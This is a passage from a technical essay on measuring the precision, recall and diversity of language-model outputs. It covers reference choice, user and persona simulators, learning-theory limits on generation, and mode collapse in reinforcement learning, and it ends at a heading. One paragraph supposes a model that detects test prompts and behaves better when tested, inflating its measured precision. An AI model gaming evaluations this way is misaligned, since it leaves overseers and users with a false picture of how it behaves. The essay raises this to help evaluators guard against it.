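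Editing removes some poor work but can introduce other biases. Le Bronnec and colleagues used highly rated Wikipedia articles as the reference in their biography experiment. Mistral Instruct repeatedly wrote about Marie Curie when given one example in its prompt. Its recall was low, as it should have been, but its precision was also very low. Le Bronnec and colleagues attribute the low precision to the scarcity of scientists in the reference. Some of the biographies contain errors, but if that explanation is right, biographies without errors would also have scored badly.

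Low precision was more justified for Llama 2 7B, given 11 examples. One of its biographies describes a footballer who died in 1995 and helped manage Derby County to promotion in 2007. An evaluator cannot tell from a low score alone whether a text has an unusual subject or is wrong. Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that a biased reference favours models with the same bias, and suggest computing the scores separately for groups such as genders or ethnic minorities.

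### Models as the reference

For creative writing, Le Bronnec and colleagues had no human reference at all. They wrote 50 instructions, such as "Write a modern day fairy tale", and collected 4,000 texts from each of five chatbots. They then used the texts of one chatbot as the reference for the others, and repeated the comparison with a different chatbot as the reference. The averages over five runs were:

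| Model | Precision against Llama 2 70B Chat | Recall against Llama 2 70B Chat | Precision against Mistral 7B Instruct | Recall against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

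Nearly all of Mistral's texts fall within the estimated range of the largest Llama model, while about 17% of Llama's texts fall outside Mistral's range. Llama therefore seems to have the wider range, though Mistral's recall had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. Swapping which model is the reference adds no independent evidence, because it only swaps precision and recall. The values 0.99 and 0.98 are thus two estimates of the same quantity, as are 0.83 and 0.82.

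The scores do not show which model writes better. Llama's additional texts could be more inventive than Mistral's or worse. The reference model gets perfect scores by construction, and a better model would lose precision for every text outside the reference model's range. The precision of Llama 2 13B falls from 0.95 to 0.77 when Mistral becomes the reference, although its writing has not changed. At least one of the two references must therefore differ from the set of acceptable texts, and probably both do.

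The comparison does measure how closely one model resembles another. This is useful for checking, for example, whether a small model trained to imitate a large one produces as wide a range of outputs.

Pooling the outputs of several models may not give a fairer reference, because the models may all favour the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor rather than several, 85.1% used a river.

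If those 617 responses were the reference and all river metaphors counted as the same answer, a model that always compared time to a river would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.85. Time was among the least varied of the study's 12 topics, so responses on most of the others would be harder to cover.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with user simulators, which are language models that play a person talking to an assistant so that developers can test the assistant without recruiting people. They compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. Another model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, and the researchers embedded these descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters.

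They measured differences by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most about 0.69. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. The smallest divergence between any simulator and real users was 0.246, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. Real users were often terse and commanding, while Gemini used too many greetings and thanks. If a pool of simulators served as the reference, a new simulator could therefore look realistic just because it resembled the others.

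Pooling helps when models differ. A random mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came slightly closer to real users than either did alone, with a divergence of 0.226, whereas mixing two similar simulators brought no gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports larger gains from choosing the best model for each question. By that paper's measure, the best single model covered 33.5% to 47.0% of the answers, depending on the prompt template, and the best model for each question covered 43.6% to 59.6%. Models can therefore complement one another, but these results don't show what all of them miss.

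### Matching a population or spanning its range

People who agree on which outputs are acceptable may still disagree on how often each should occur. If a reference gave answers A to D equal weight, the first chatbot's precision would still be 0.8, but its recall would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. Omitting D, which people rarely give, would count more heavily against it.

The choice of reference matters for simulated users. If one type of user makes up 1% of the population, a simulator that never produces that type loses only 0.01 of recall against a reference that copies the population, even though that may be the type of user for whom an assistant fails.

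*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) describes a method that tries to match how often attributes occur in real examples. A language model compares small groups of examples and lists the attributes that vary, such as whether a user pastes in code. The model then labels the whole collection, and a program estimates how often the attributes occur together. For each new output, the program draws a combination of attributes at roughly those frequencies, and a model writes something to fit.

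They first tested the method on weather reports for ten cities. The source was 300 reports based on real weather from 2016, and the reference was the weather of 2017. A combination of temperature, sky, wind and precipitation counted as covered if it occurred in at least one generated report:

| How GPT-5-mini wrote the reports | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| From the name of the city alone | 21% |
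| With all 300 source reports in the prompt | 24% |
| From attributes drawn by the new method | 68% |
| From combinations drawn using the original weather categories | 83% |

The model could write reports for many kinds of weather when told which to describe, but it rarely did so without that instruction, even with 300 examples available. The last row shows roughly what the method could have achieved with the right categories, so 68% is better than it first appears.

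For simulated users, Triaridis and colleagues followed the protocol of Mehri and colleagues with the same 5,000 coding conversations and took the attributes from 600 others. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 produced at least one user in 63% of the clusters that contained real users. With the sampled attributes, this share rose to 78% and the divergence from real users fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Giving the simulator a stock persona suited to coding lowered the share to 59%. Such personas lowered it for four of the five models tested, so simulated users with different personas do not necessarily behave differently in the ways that matter to an assistant.

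In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind study, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that stress tests should include rare and extreme users, so matching frequencies is the wrong aim. They sought to span the whole range of possible traits. Their persona generator is a program that turns a short description of a setting into a group of characters, who then answer a questionnaire. They improved the generator over 500 rounds using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions.

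Their main coverage score uses 10,000 random points from the space of possible questionnaire results as its reference, rather than a human population, and counts how many lie near a persona. On ten questionnaires not used in the optimisation, the best generator covered 82% of the points, compared with 73% for Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics.

A reference of this kind treats every combination of traits as acceptable, including combinations that no real person has. Paglieri and colleagues therefore also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people who had taken a standard personality test:

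| Method | Personas within the human range | Human range covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator written by Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise variety | 100.0% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 100.0% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| A name and nothing else | 100.0% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The two percentages estimate precision and recall, and the KL divergence is lower when the frequencies match better. A model that had only each persona's name had perfect precision but covered little more than a quarter of the human range. The evolved generator lost 2 points of precision and gained at least 8.8 points of recall over the other methods.

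It also matched human frequencies best, so Paglieri and colleagues conclude that spanning the range does not conflict with matching frequencies. The comparison with Nemotron is weak evidence for this, because that collection matches demographics, not personality. A more likely explanation is that current models produce such a narrow range of people that almost any widening brings them closer to a real population. This fits the results of Triaridis and colleagues, in which matching frequencies also widened the range. A generator that spread its personas evenly over every trait would eventually produce far more extreme personalities than any real population contains.

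Paglieri and colleagues reply that one can resample a population covering the full range to match any target distribution. That requires knowing the target frequencies and covering the range, but the best generator covered about 63% of it. Someone who wants to predict how many users an assistant will satisfy needs realistic frequencies, while range matters more for finding the users it will fail.

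### How pooling prompts hides repetition

Evaluators often combine outputs from many prompts before measuring them. Suppose each of 100 prompts has ten equally common acceptable answers, and a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Its recall for each prompt is 0.1, but the pool contains 100 different answers and looks varied. As Triaridis and colleagues put it, changing the prompt creates "an impression of variety", while the model fills in whatever the prompt doesn't specify the same way each time.

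Pooling can also raise recall itself. If P_i and Q_i are the reference and model distributions for prompt i, and there are n equally weighted prompts, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} P_i\Big(\bigcup_j \mathrm{supp}\,Q_j\Big)}_{\text{pooled recall}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} P_i\big(\mathrm{supp}\,Q_i\big)}_{\text{average recall per prompt}}$$

The left side counts an answer if the model gave it to any prompt. In the example, both sides are 0.1 when no two prompts share an answer. But suppose every prompt asks for a story and the ten acceptable answers are ten genres. A model that always answered the first prompt with a western, the second with a romance, and so on through the genres would have a pooled recall of 1. Precision has the same problem, because an answer that is wrong for its own prompt counts as acceptable if it suits another.

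The number of samples per prompt can change the estimate too. Suppose answers to the same prompt lie closer together than answers to different prompts. If an evaluator using the ball method draws one answer per prompt, each answer's nearest neighbours belong to other prompts, so its ball contains all the acceptable answers to its own prompt and estimated recall is close to 1. If the evaluator draws 20 answers per prompt, each answer's nearest neighbours are copies of itself. The balls shrink to points, and estimated recall falls to the correct value of 0.1. The web-page experiment of Le Bronnec and colleagues resembles the case with one answer per prompt, because the models continued the openings of randomly chosen articles. Its recall scores are therefore a poor measure of how much a model repeats itself when it gets the same request again.

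The professional prompt writers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) already distinguished variety among the outputs for one input from differences between prompts. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to look for rare behaviour.

The remedy is to compute recall for each prompt and then average the results. For a similar reason, Wu and Farnia kept each prompt's total weight fixed in their study of short continuations, so that their method could adjust only the variety of continuations within a prompt. Computing recall for each prompt is expensive for essays and stories because every prompt needs its own set of human answers.

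Choosing a reference is easier when each question comes with a list of valid answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) used Ambrosia, a benchmark of ambiguous questions with their possible interpretations. On average, the pool of outputs sampled for each question contained at most 42% of the listed interpretations. Two versions of a method for selecting varied outputs from these pools kept only 52% to 53% of the interpretations the pools contained.

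### Specifying the model distribution

A model's name does not identify a single distribution, because Q also depends on how people use the model, including the format of the prompt and sampling settings such as temperature and nucleus sampling. *The Price of Format* (2025) compared the standard chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, with a minimal prompt. The chat template reduced variety in every model and type of task it tested.

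A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, has a less predictable effect. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that telling a model to give every user a novel answer helped only marginally, as did rewording the request. Showing the model its earlier answers and asking for a different one worked better. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the variety of embeddings, so the result may depend on the instruction and the measure.

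A score for independent conversations may therefore not apply to a single long conversation. Triaridis and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with design tools, build 3D models of folding chairs. It built 20 chairs in separate runs and another 20 in a sequence where it was told to make each one different. The sequence was more varied, but another agent gave it an average quality rating of 71, compared with 82 for the separate runs. When the designs used attributes drawn from real chairs, they were the most varied and had an average rating of 84. The same model produced all three distributions, and a user could reasonably want any of them.

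Tools can also extend the support. With web search, a model can write about events that happened after its training instead of guessing at them.

A model that detected tests and changed its behaviour would be a more serious violation of the assumption that Q is fixed. Suppose it detected 80% of test prompts, and 95% of its outputs were acceptable when it did and 70% when it did not. Measured precision would be 0.90, but ordinary users would get 0.70. More samples would not correct the error, because they would all come from the wrong distribution. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using prompts from ordinary use and removing anything in the setting that suggests a test.

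### Which comparisons to report

An evaluator without an undisputed reference should report scores against several references, along with the conditions that define Q: the model version, system prompt, chat format, tools, sampling settings and number of outputs per prompt. The absolute scores will often differ between references, so the evaluator should look for model rankings that stay the same.

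In the creative-writing experiment, three models were scored against both references. Vicuna had the lowest precision both times, and Llama 2 7B had the lowest recall both times. The order of Llama 2 7B and 13B by precision reversed, but by no more than the variation between runs. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Vicuna strays furthest from the other models' writing, but not a claim about which Llama model is more precise.

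Rankings can also change when one human reference is replaced by another that is equally good. *References Matter* (2025) used documents that several people had each summarized. It repeatedly chose human summaries at random as the reference, ranked the systems against them, and compared the 100 rankings. With one reference per document, rankings by ROUGE and BLEU, which count shared sequences of words, agreed only weakly to moderately from one draw to the next, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings by measures that compare meaning were more stable. An evaluator could do the same for precision and recall by repeatedly redrawing the reference set and reporting how often each model scores highest.

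Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, propose publishing each score with its range across references. They studied a six-language benchmark for finding personal information in text. Swapping one set of expert labels for another changed the score of the same output by 4.95 points in one case and 2.00 in another. The published reference was partly a copy of one of the outputs being tested. Story collections that contain AI output have the same fault, although this study scored labels rather than generated text.

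Robustness to technical choices is worth reporting, but it doesn't establish robustness to the choice of reference. Mehri and colleagues found that their ranking of user simulators changed little when they used other embeddings (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) or other clustering methods and numbers of clusters (at least 0.94). All these checks used real users from the same collection of conversations, so they cannot show whether the ranking would hold for other people.

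They also compared two sets of real users with each other. The divergence for coding was 0.028, compared with 0.246 for the best simulator, so sampling noise explains little of the simulator's divergence. A second human sample gives this baseline for any reference. Without it, a reader cannot tell how far a score of 0.8 is from the best score people would get.

Agreement between references means more when they come from different sources. Three collections from the same fiction forum would probably give similar model rankings, but this could be because they all reflect the tastes of the forum's members. Comparing rankings from an unedited forum and an edited anthology would be a stronger test.

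## What can be achieved from examples alone

A reference collection shows some acceptable outputs but does not state the rule that makes them acceptable. A model trained on the collection must generalize without knowing that rule, and an evaluator who compares a new output with the examples must judge it without knowing the rule either. Learning theorists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which the rule could be any on a possibly infinite list. Because their theorems hold for models of any size and design, the theorems show which failures of quality or coverage come from the examples and not from the model.

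### A game with an unknown set of valid outputs

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the problem as a game between an adversary and a generator. A language here is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks a language S from a list that both players know. At each step the adversary shows one string from S, in any order, as long as every string in S eventually appears. The generator then outputs a string of its own, and nobody tells it whether that string is in S. The generator wins if, from some step onwards, all its outputs are strings in S that the adversary has not yet shown.

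Suppose the strings are positive whole numbers and the languages on the list are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. If the first example is 12, the language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Multiples of 12 belong to all six, so they are safe outputs. If 18 comes next, multiples of 6 become safe, and after 20 so do all even numbers. The generator starts with a narrow set and widens it until it has found S.

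Other lists are harder because no finite number of examples can distinguish a large language from a much thinner one. Consider this list:

- Candidate 1 contains all positive whole numbers.
- Candidate m, for m = 2, 3, 4 and so on, contains the numbers from 1 to m and all multiples of 2^m.

Candidate 3, for example, contains 1, 2, 3 and the multiples of 8. A learner that had to name the language could never be sure of succeeding. The adversary could show 1, 2 and multiples of 4 until the learner named candidate 2. The learner must do so eventually, because candidate 2 might be the answer. If the largest number shown so far was 40, the adversary would then fill in the missing numbers below 40 and continue with multiples of 2^40 until the learner named candidate 40. The adversary could repeat this forever and so show every whole number. The answer would then be candidate 1, but the learner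 would have named a wrong candidate infinitely often.

Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples alone is impossible in general. Dana Angluin later worked out which collections of languages allow it, and few interesting ones do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating valid strings is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

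An evaluator has the harder task. Given the examples 1 to 6, the number 7 is valid under candidate 1 but invalid under candidate 6. If a model outputs 7, the evaluator can't tell whether that is a mistake or a valid number missing from the examples, so they can't determine the model's exact precision.

### How the generator stays safe

At step t, the method of Kleinberg and Mullainathan considers the first t candidates and discards those that lack one of the examples. It then looks for candidates that lie entirely inside every earlier survivor, picks the last of these, and outputs its smallest unseen member. If the adversary has chosen candidate 1 and simply counts upwards, the game goes like this:

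| Step | Examples so far | Set the method generates from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All whole numbers | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 and multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 3 and multiples of 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 to 4 and multiples of 16 | 16 |

The method works because only finitely many candidates come before S on the list. Once the examples have eliminated the earlier candidates that do not contain all of S, S passes the test. Any later candidate that passes must be contained in S, so from then on the method always chooses S or a part of it.

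But the generator cannot detect when it has reached S, so it keeps moving down the list. In the example, it outputs powers of 2 forever. All of them are valid, but they include only 10 of the first 1,024 numbers and 20 of the first 1,048,576. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this narrowing to mode collapse and asked whether validity always requires it.

### Full coverage without errors

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, gave an answer for a version of the game with probabilities. The training set E_n consists of n independent draws from a reference distribution P whose support is S, and training on it produces a model distribution Q_n. They define two properties, which must hold for every P whose support is a language on the list:

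$$\text{consistency: } \Pr\big[\mathrm{supp}\,Q_n \subseteq S \setminus E_n\big] \to 1, \qquad \text{breadth: } \Pr\big[\mathrm{supp}\,Q_n \supseteq S \setminus E_n\big] \to 1$$

Here S∖E_n is the set of valid strings outside the training set, and the limits are taken as n grows. A consistent model eventually produces only valid new strings, and a model with breadth can eventually produce all of them. Kalavasis and colleagues note that letting the model repeat training examples would not change their results on breadth. With that change, having both properties means that support precision and support recall both equal 1.

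They proved that if no learner can identify the languages in a collection, no generator from a large class can achieve both properties. The class contains every generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. This includes any model that generates one token at a time, even if it also calls other software.

The idea of the proof is that a model with both properties could be used to identify the language S, which is impossible for these collections. One could compare the model's possible outputs with each candidate, string by string. Every wrong candidate would differ from the outputs somewhere, so the first candidate that never differed would be S.

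In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) found a collection for which no generator of any kind can combine validity with full coverage. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas then showed that, for any countable collection, some generator can achieve both exactly when every language L in the collection has a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings from L that is not contained in any candidate that is a proper subset of L. In the example, candidate 1 has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers up to m is also contained in candidate m.

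Letting the generator miss a finite number of valid strings helps with some collections. For example, a generator can now succeed when the candidates are the set of all whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them. But it still fails for the collection of regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. These are far simpler than human languages.

These theorems concern perfect consistency and perfect breadth. A language model that can produce every text has breadth but lacks consistency, even if it writes something invalid only once in a trillion times. The theorems don't set a minimum error rate, and Kalavasis and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala that does. Under certain assumptions, the share of false outputs is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration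 and a term that shrinks with more data. If 5% of facts appeared only once, a perfectly calibrated model with plenty of data would be wrong at least about 5% of the time.

### What negative examples change

Valid examples can rule out a candidate that is too small, but not one that is too large. If S is candidate 4, every example the adversary shows also belongs to candidate 1. One negative example, such as 5 labeled as invalid, would eliminate candidate 1.

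Gold showed that a learner given both positive and negative examples can identify the target language S in any countable collection. It can do this by naming the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before S disagrees with S about some string, so once the learner has seen the labels of these strings, it names S from then on. Kalavasis and colleagues used this result to prove that a generator with negative examples can have both consistency and breadth for every countable collection, and that its chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of labelled examples grows.

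They take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. I think they are right about the kind of information feedback provides, but less so about the amount. The theorem assumes that every invalid string will eventually appear with a correct label, whereas human raters or automatic tests judge only a tiny part of what a model could write.

### Covering a share of the valid outputs

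A generator that cannot cover everything may still be able to cover a good part of it. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured that part by ranking the valid strings, for instance by importance, and calculating the share of the top N that the generator outputs at some point. The lower density is the limit of the smallest values that this share keeps returning to as N grows:

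$$\text{lower density} = \liminf_{N\to\infty} \frac{\big|G \cap \{s_1, \dots, s_N\}\big|}{N}$$

Lower density is the limit inferior, as n grows, of the fraction of the first n valid strings, in order of rank, that the generator ever outputs. For example, the powers of 2 have a lower density of 0 among the whole numbers. In 2025, Kleinberg and Wei devised a generator that, for every countable collection of languages, eventually produces only valid strings and has a lower density of at least 1/8. Later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised this guarantee to 1/2 and showed that no generator can guarantee more.

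A lower density of 1/2 is better than it sounds, because no generator could guarantee more, even if it knew S. The adversary could always show the highest-ranked string that neither player had used yet, and so take half of every stretch of the ranking. The generator gets no credit for strings it has already seen, but those strings are available in the examples.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, reached 1/2 with a small change to the original method, making the generator wait exponentially longer before it considers each further candidate. In the example, the adversary's best strategy is to show the odd numbers in order while the generator outputs the even ones. By the time the generator considers candidate 10, the adversary has already shown 11, which candidate 10 lacks, so the generator keeps drawing from all whole numbers. Cai and colleagues also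 proved that a generator that makes random choices can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, if the adversary fixes the order of the examples in advance.

The guarantee is weaker if the adversary can withhold some valid strings forever, just as real training sets omit some valid strings. If the strings it shows have lower density α among all valid strings, the best guarantee is α/2. For example, if the training examples come from only a fifth of the valid outputs, the most coverage that can be guaranteed for a generator that stops making errors is a tenth.

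A high density can also hide large gaps. Suppose a generator outputs every whole number except those from 2^k to 2^k + k, for every k. The gaps grow without limit, but their share of the numbers shrinks to zero, so the lower density is 1. In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measured coverage in the worst large region instead. They proved that, for some collections, every eventually valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Recall can also hide gaps, because it too is an average over the reference.

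In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei calculated the best possible coverage of the worst region. When the strings lie along a line, this ranges from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection of languages, and one generator can achieve the best value for every language in the collection. When the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as embeddings do, a generator that does as well as possible for one language may have to do worse for another, so its designer must decide which possible languages matter most.

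### Rare errors in exchange for coverage

All these generators must eventually stop making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) relaxes that requirement by treating the problem as one of precision and recall. It defines recall as the lower density and precision as the long-run share of outputs that are valid. Precision can then be 1 even if errors never stop, as long as their share of the outputs falls to zero.

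Their generator plays safe at most steps, but at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on it tries the next string from a list of all possible strings, valid or not. Only nine of its first 1,000 outputs are such trials. Because it tries every string that the adversary never shows, it eventually produces all the withheld valid ones. If the strings the adversary shows have a steady density in S, the guarantees are:

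| Share of valid strings ever shown | Recall if errors must stop | Recall if errors only become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Trials are worthwhile only when the adversary withholds more than a third of the valid strings. The gain in the last row is also less useful than it looks, because recall counts a string fully however late it arrives, and the generator makes its hundredth trial only at step 2^100, or about 10^30. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds the requirement that breadth be timely and finds strong impossibility results for generators that must stop making errors. Allowing a small rate of errors makes timely breadth possible in some of these cases.

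The trade-off between errors and coverage depends on the collection. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every combination of error rate and density, some collection allows that combination but no stricter one.

### Where the comparison with precision and recall fails

Validity corresponds to precision and breadth to recall, but lower density ignores how often people produce each string. Suppose people say 1 half of the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that can produce only the powers of 2 from 2 upwards then has a support recall of 0.32 but a lower density of 0, while one that can produce every number except 1 to 10 has a support recall of 0.001 but a lower density of 1. This is because lower density depends on strings far down the ranking, which users may never see.

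It also depends on the ranking, much as recall depends on the choice of reference. Cai and colleagues showed that a single generator can reach 1/2 for any finite number of rankings at once, which makes the choice of ranking matter less. People who agree on what is valid but disagree on what is important could therefore use the same generator.

Most of the theorems give no bound on how many examples a generator needs. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that for each language in a countable collection, some fixed number of different examples is enough, whatever their order. In the example above, if S is candidate m, m different numbers are enough. Nobody knows the position of English on such a list, so the theorem gives no usable figure for it. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) determines which collections allow valid generation, including uncountable ones, but gives no such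 bound.

The basic game also assumes that every example is valid, but real datasets contain mistakes and, increasingly, the output of earlier models. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) lets the adversary present the generator's own past outputs as examples. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs about such games, shows that replay can make one task impossible even for a collection of three languages. In this task, a deterministic generator must name a language from the collection at each step, and from some step on, every language it names must be contained in S. With only valid examples, this is possible for every countable collection.

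## Using a checker in place of a reference

For some tasks, a program can decide whether an output is correct without comparing it with a collection of examples. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a mathematical proof written in its own language only if every step follows. Test suites similarly check computer programs, and for many maths problems, comparing the final answer with a known one is enough. A checker also marks wrong outputs as wrong, information that a collection of valid examples lacks.

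Let v(y) be 1 if the checker accepts output y and 0 otherwise. The acceptable set S consists of every output with v(y) = 1, whether or not anyone has written it before. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that pass. Measuring it requires no corpus or embedding, and a valid proof in an unusual style no longer lowers the score.

Recall is harder, because it depends on how much weight each acceptable output carries, and a checker assigns no weights. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the weights from the base model, which here means the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

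$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,v(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,v(y)$$

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives output y, and Z is the probability that its output is correct. Suppose the model gives correct proof A 6% of the time, correct proof B 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. Then Z is 0.08, and the target p gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this target the filtered model. One can sample from it by running the base model and discarding the failures, but that takes about 12 attempts per valid proof in this example and could take millions for a hard theorem. Training aims to produce a model that samples from p directly.

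Among all distributions q that contain only correct outputs, the filtered model is the closest to the base model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p) + \log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q‖p) is zero only if q equals p. A model that reached this target would have perfect precision and would keep all of the base model's variety among correct outputs. It would also keep the base model's relative probabilities for those outputs, so B would still be a third as likely as A.

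### Forward and reverse divergence

The KL divergence, which MAUVE also uses, gives two ways to measure how far a model in training falls short of the target. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), averages over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model rarely produces something that the target does produce. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over the model's outputs, so it is large when the model produces something that the target hardly ever does.

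Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with two correct solutions, A and B, and one wrong answer. The base model gives all three about equally often, so the filtered model gives A and B each half the time. With the filtered model as the target, any model that ever gives the wrong answer has an infinite reverse divergence. The table therefore uses a slightly relaxed target that gives the wrong answer about twice in 100,000 attempts.

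| Model | A | B | Wrong | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 2.98 |
| Mostly A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| Almost only B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 1.31 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

The two divergences rank the four models in nearly opposite orders. The base model has the best forward divergence, although a third of its answers are wrong. The model that always gives A has the worst forward divergence but the best reverse divergence. Its reverse divergence is the logarithm of 2 because it gives A twice as often as the target does, and the absence of B adds nothing directly. A model that covered a tenth of the target, in the right proportions and without errors, would have a reverse divergence of only 2.3.

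### Why reinforcement learning favours precision

In reinforcement learning on checked problems, a model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. The usual objective has two parts:

$$J(q) = q(S) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first part, q(S), is the model's precision. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets its strength. To see what this objective aims at, define a relaxed version of the filtered model that multiplies the weight of every correct output by e^(1/β) instead of removing the wrong ones:

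$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}$$

Z_β makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, which gives the relaxed target in the table. Putting p_β into the definition of the reverse divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p_\beta) = \log Z_\beta - \frac{J(q)}{\beta}$$

Since Z_β does not depend on q, any change to q that raises J lowers the reverse divergence proportionally. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore minimises the reverse divergence from a distribution close to the filtered model, and this distribution gets closer to the filtered model as β shrinks.

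Dymetman shows how this can reduce coverage, using an example with three correct answers and two wrong ones. One model gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model but errs 7% of the time. Another errs 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer in 88% of its attempts. Measured against the filtered model at λ = 1, the first model has precision and recall of 0.93, and the second has 0.46 for both. Yet the second has the higher J whenever β is below about 0.064, and a common setting is 0.001.

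Some recent methods set β to zero. Every model that is always correct then gets the same reward, whether it produces one distinct solution or a thousand. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this objective alone causes collapse onto a few outcomes, a problem researchers had usually attributed to too little exploration.

The standard account of reverse divergence has a gap, however. Both divergences are zero when the model equals the target, so a sufficiently flexible model could reach the same optimum with either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and attributes mode collapse to the target instead. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the base model's ratios among them, whatever the value of β. If the base model gives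 A 15 times as often as B, so does the perfectly trained model. The paper proposes adding β log(π_base(z)/π_base(y)) to the reward of each correct answer y, where z is the correct answer the base model gives most often. This bonus cancels the base model's ratios, so all correct answers are equally likely at the optimum.

Dymetman replies in effect that real networks cannot match the filtered model exactly, so the direction of the divergence matters. A skewed target and an imperfect fit can both narrow a model, but a skewed target cannot make problems harder to solve, because a model that matched the filtered distribution would solve every problem that the base model ever solves.

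### Pass@k

Researchers usually look for such losses with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, then its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k. In practice q is unknown, so an evaluator draws n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and computes how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one of them:

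$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct attempt out of four, for example, pass@2 is 0.5. Averaging over problems gives the model's score. Pass@1 is the average precision.

The ranking of two models by pass@k can reverse as k grows. Suppose one model has a 0.9 chance of solving each problem in half of the set on any attempt and never solves the rest, while another has a 0.02 chance on every problem. The first has a pass@1 of 0.45 and the second only 0.02. The second overtakes the first at 35 attempts, and at 256 it scores 0.99, while the first cannot exceed 0.5. This happens because pass@1 depends on the average success rate, while pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

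### Proofs in Lean

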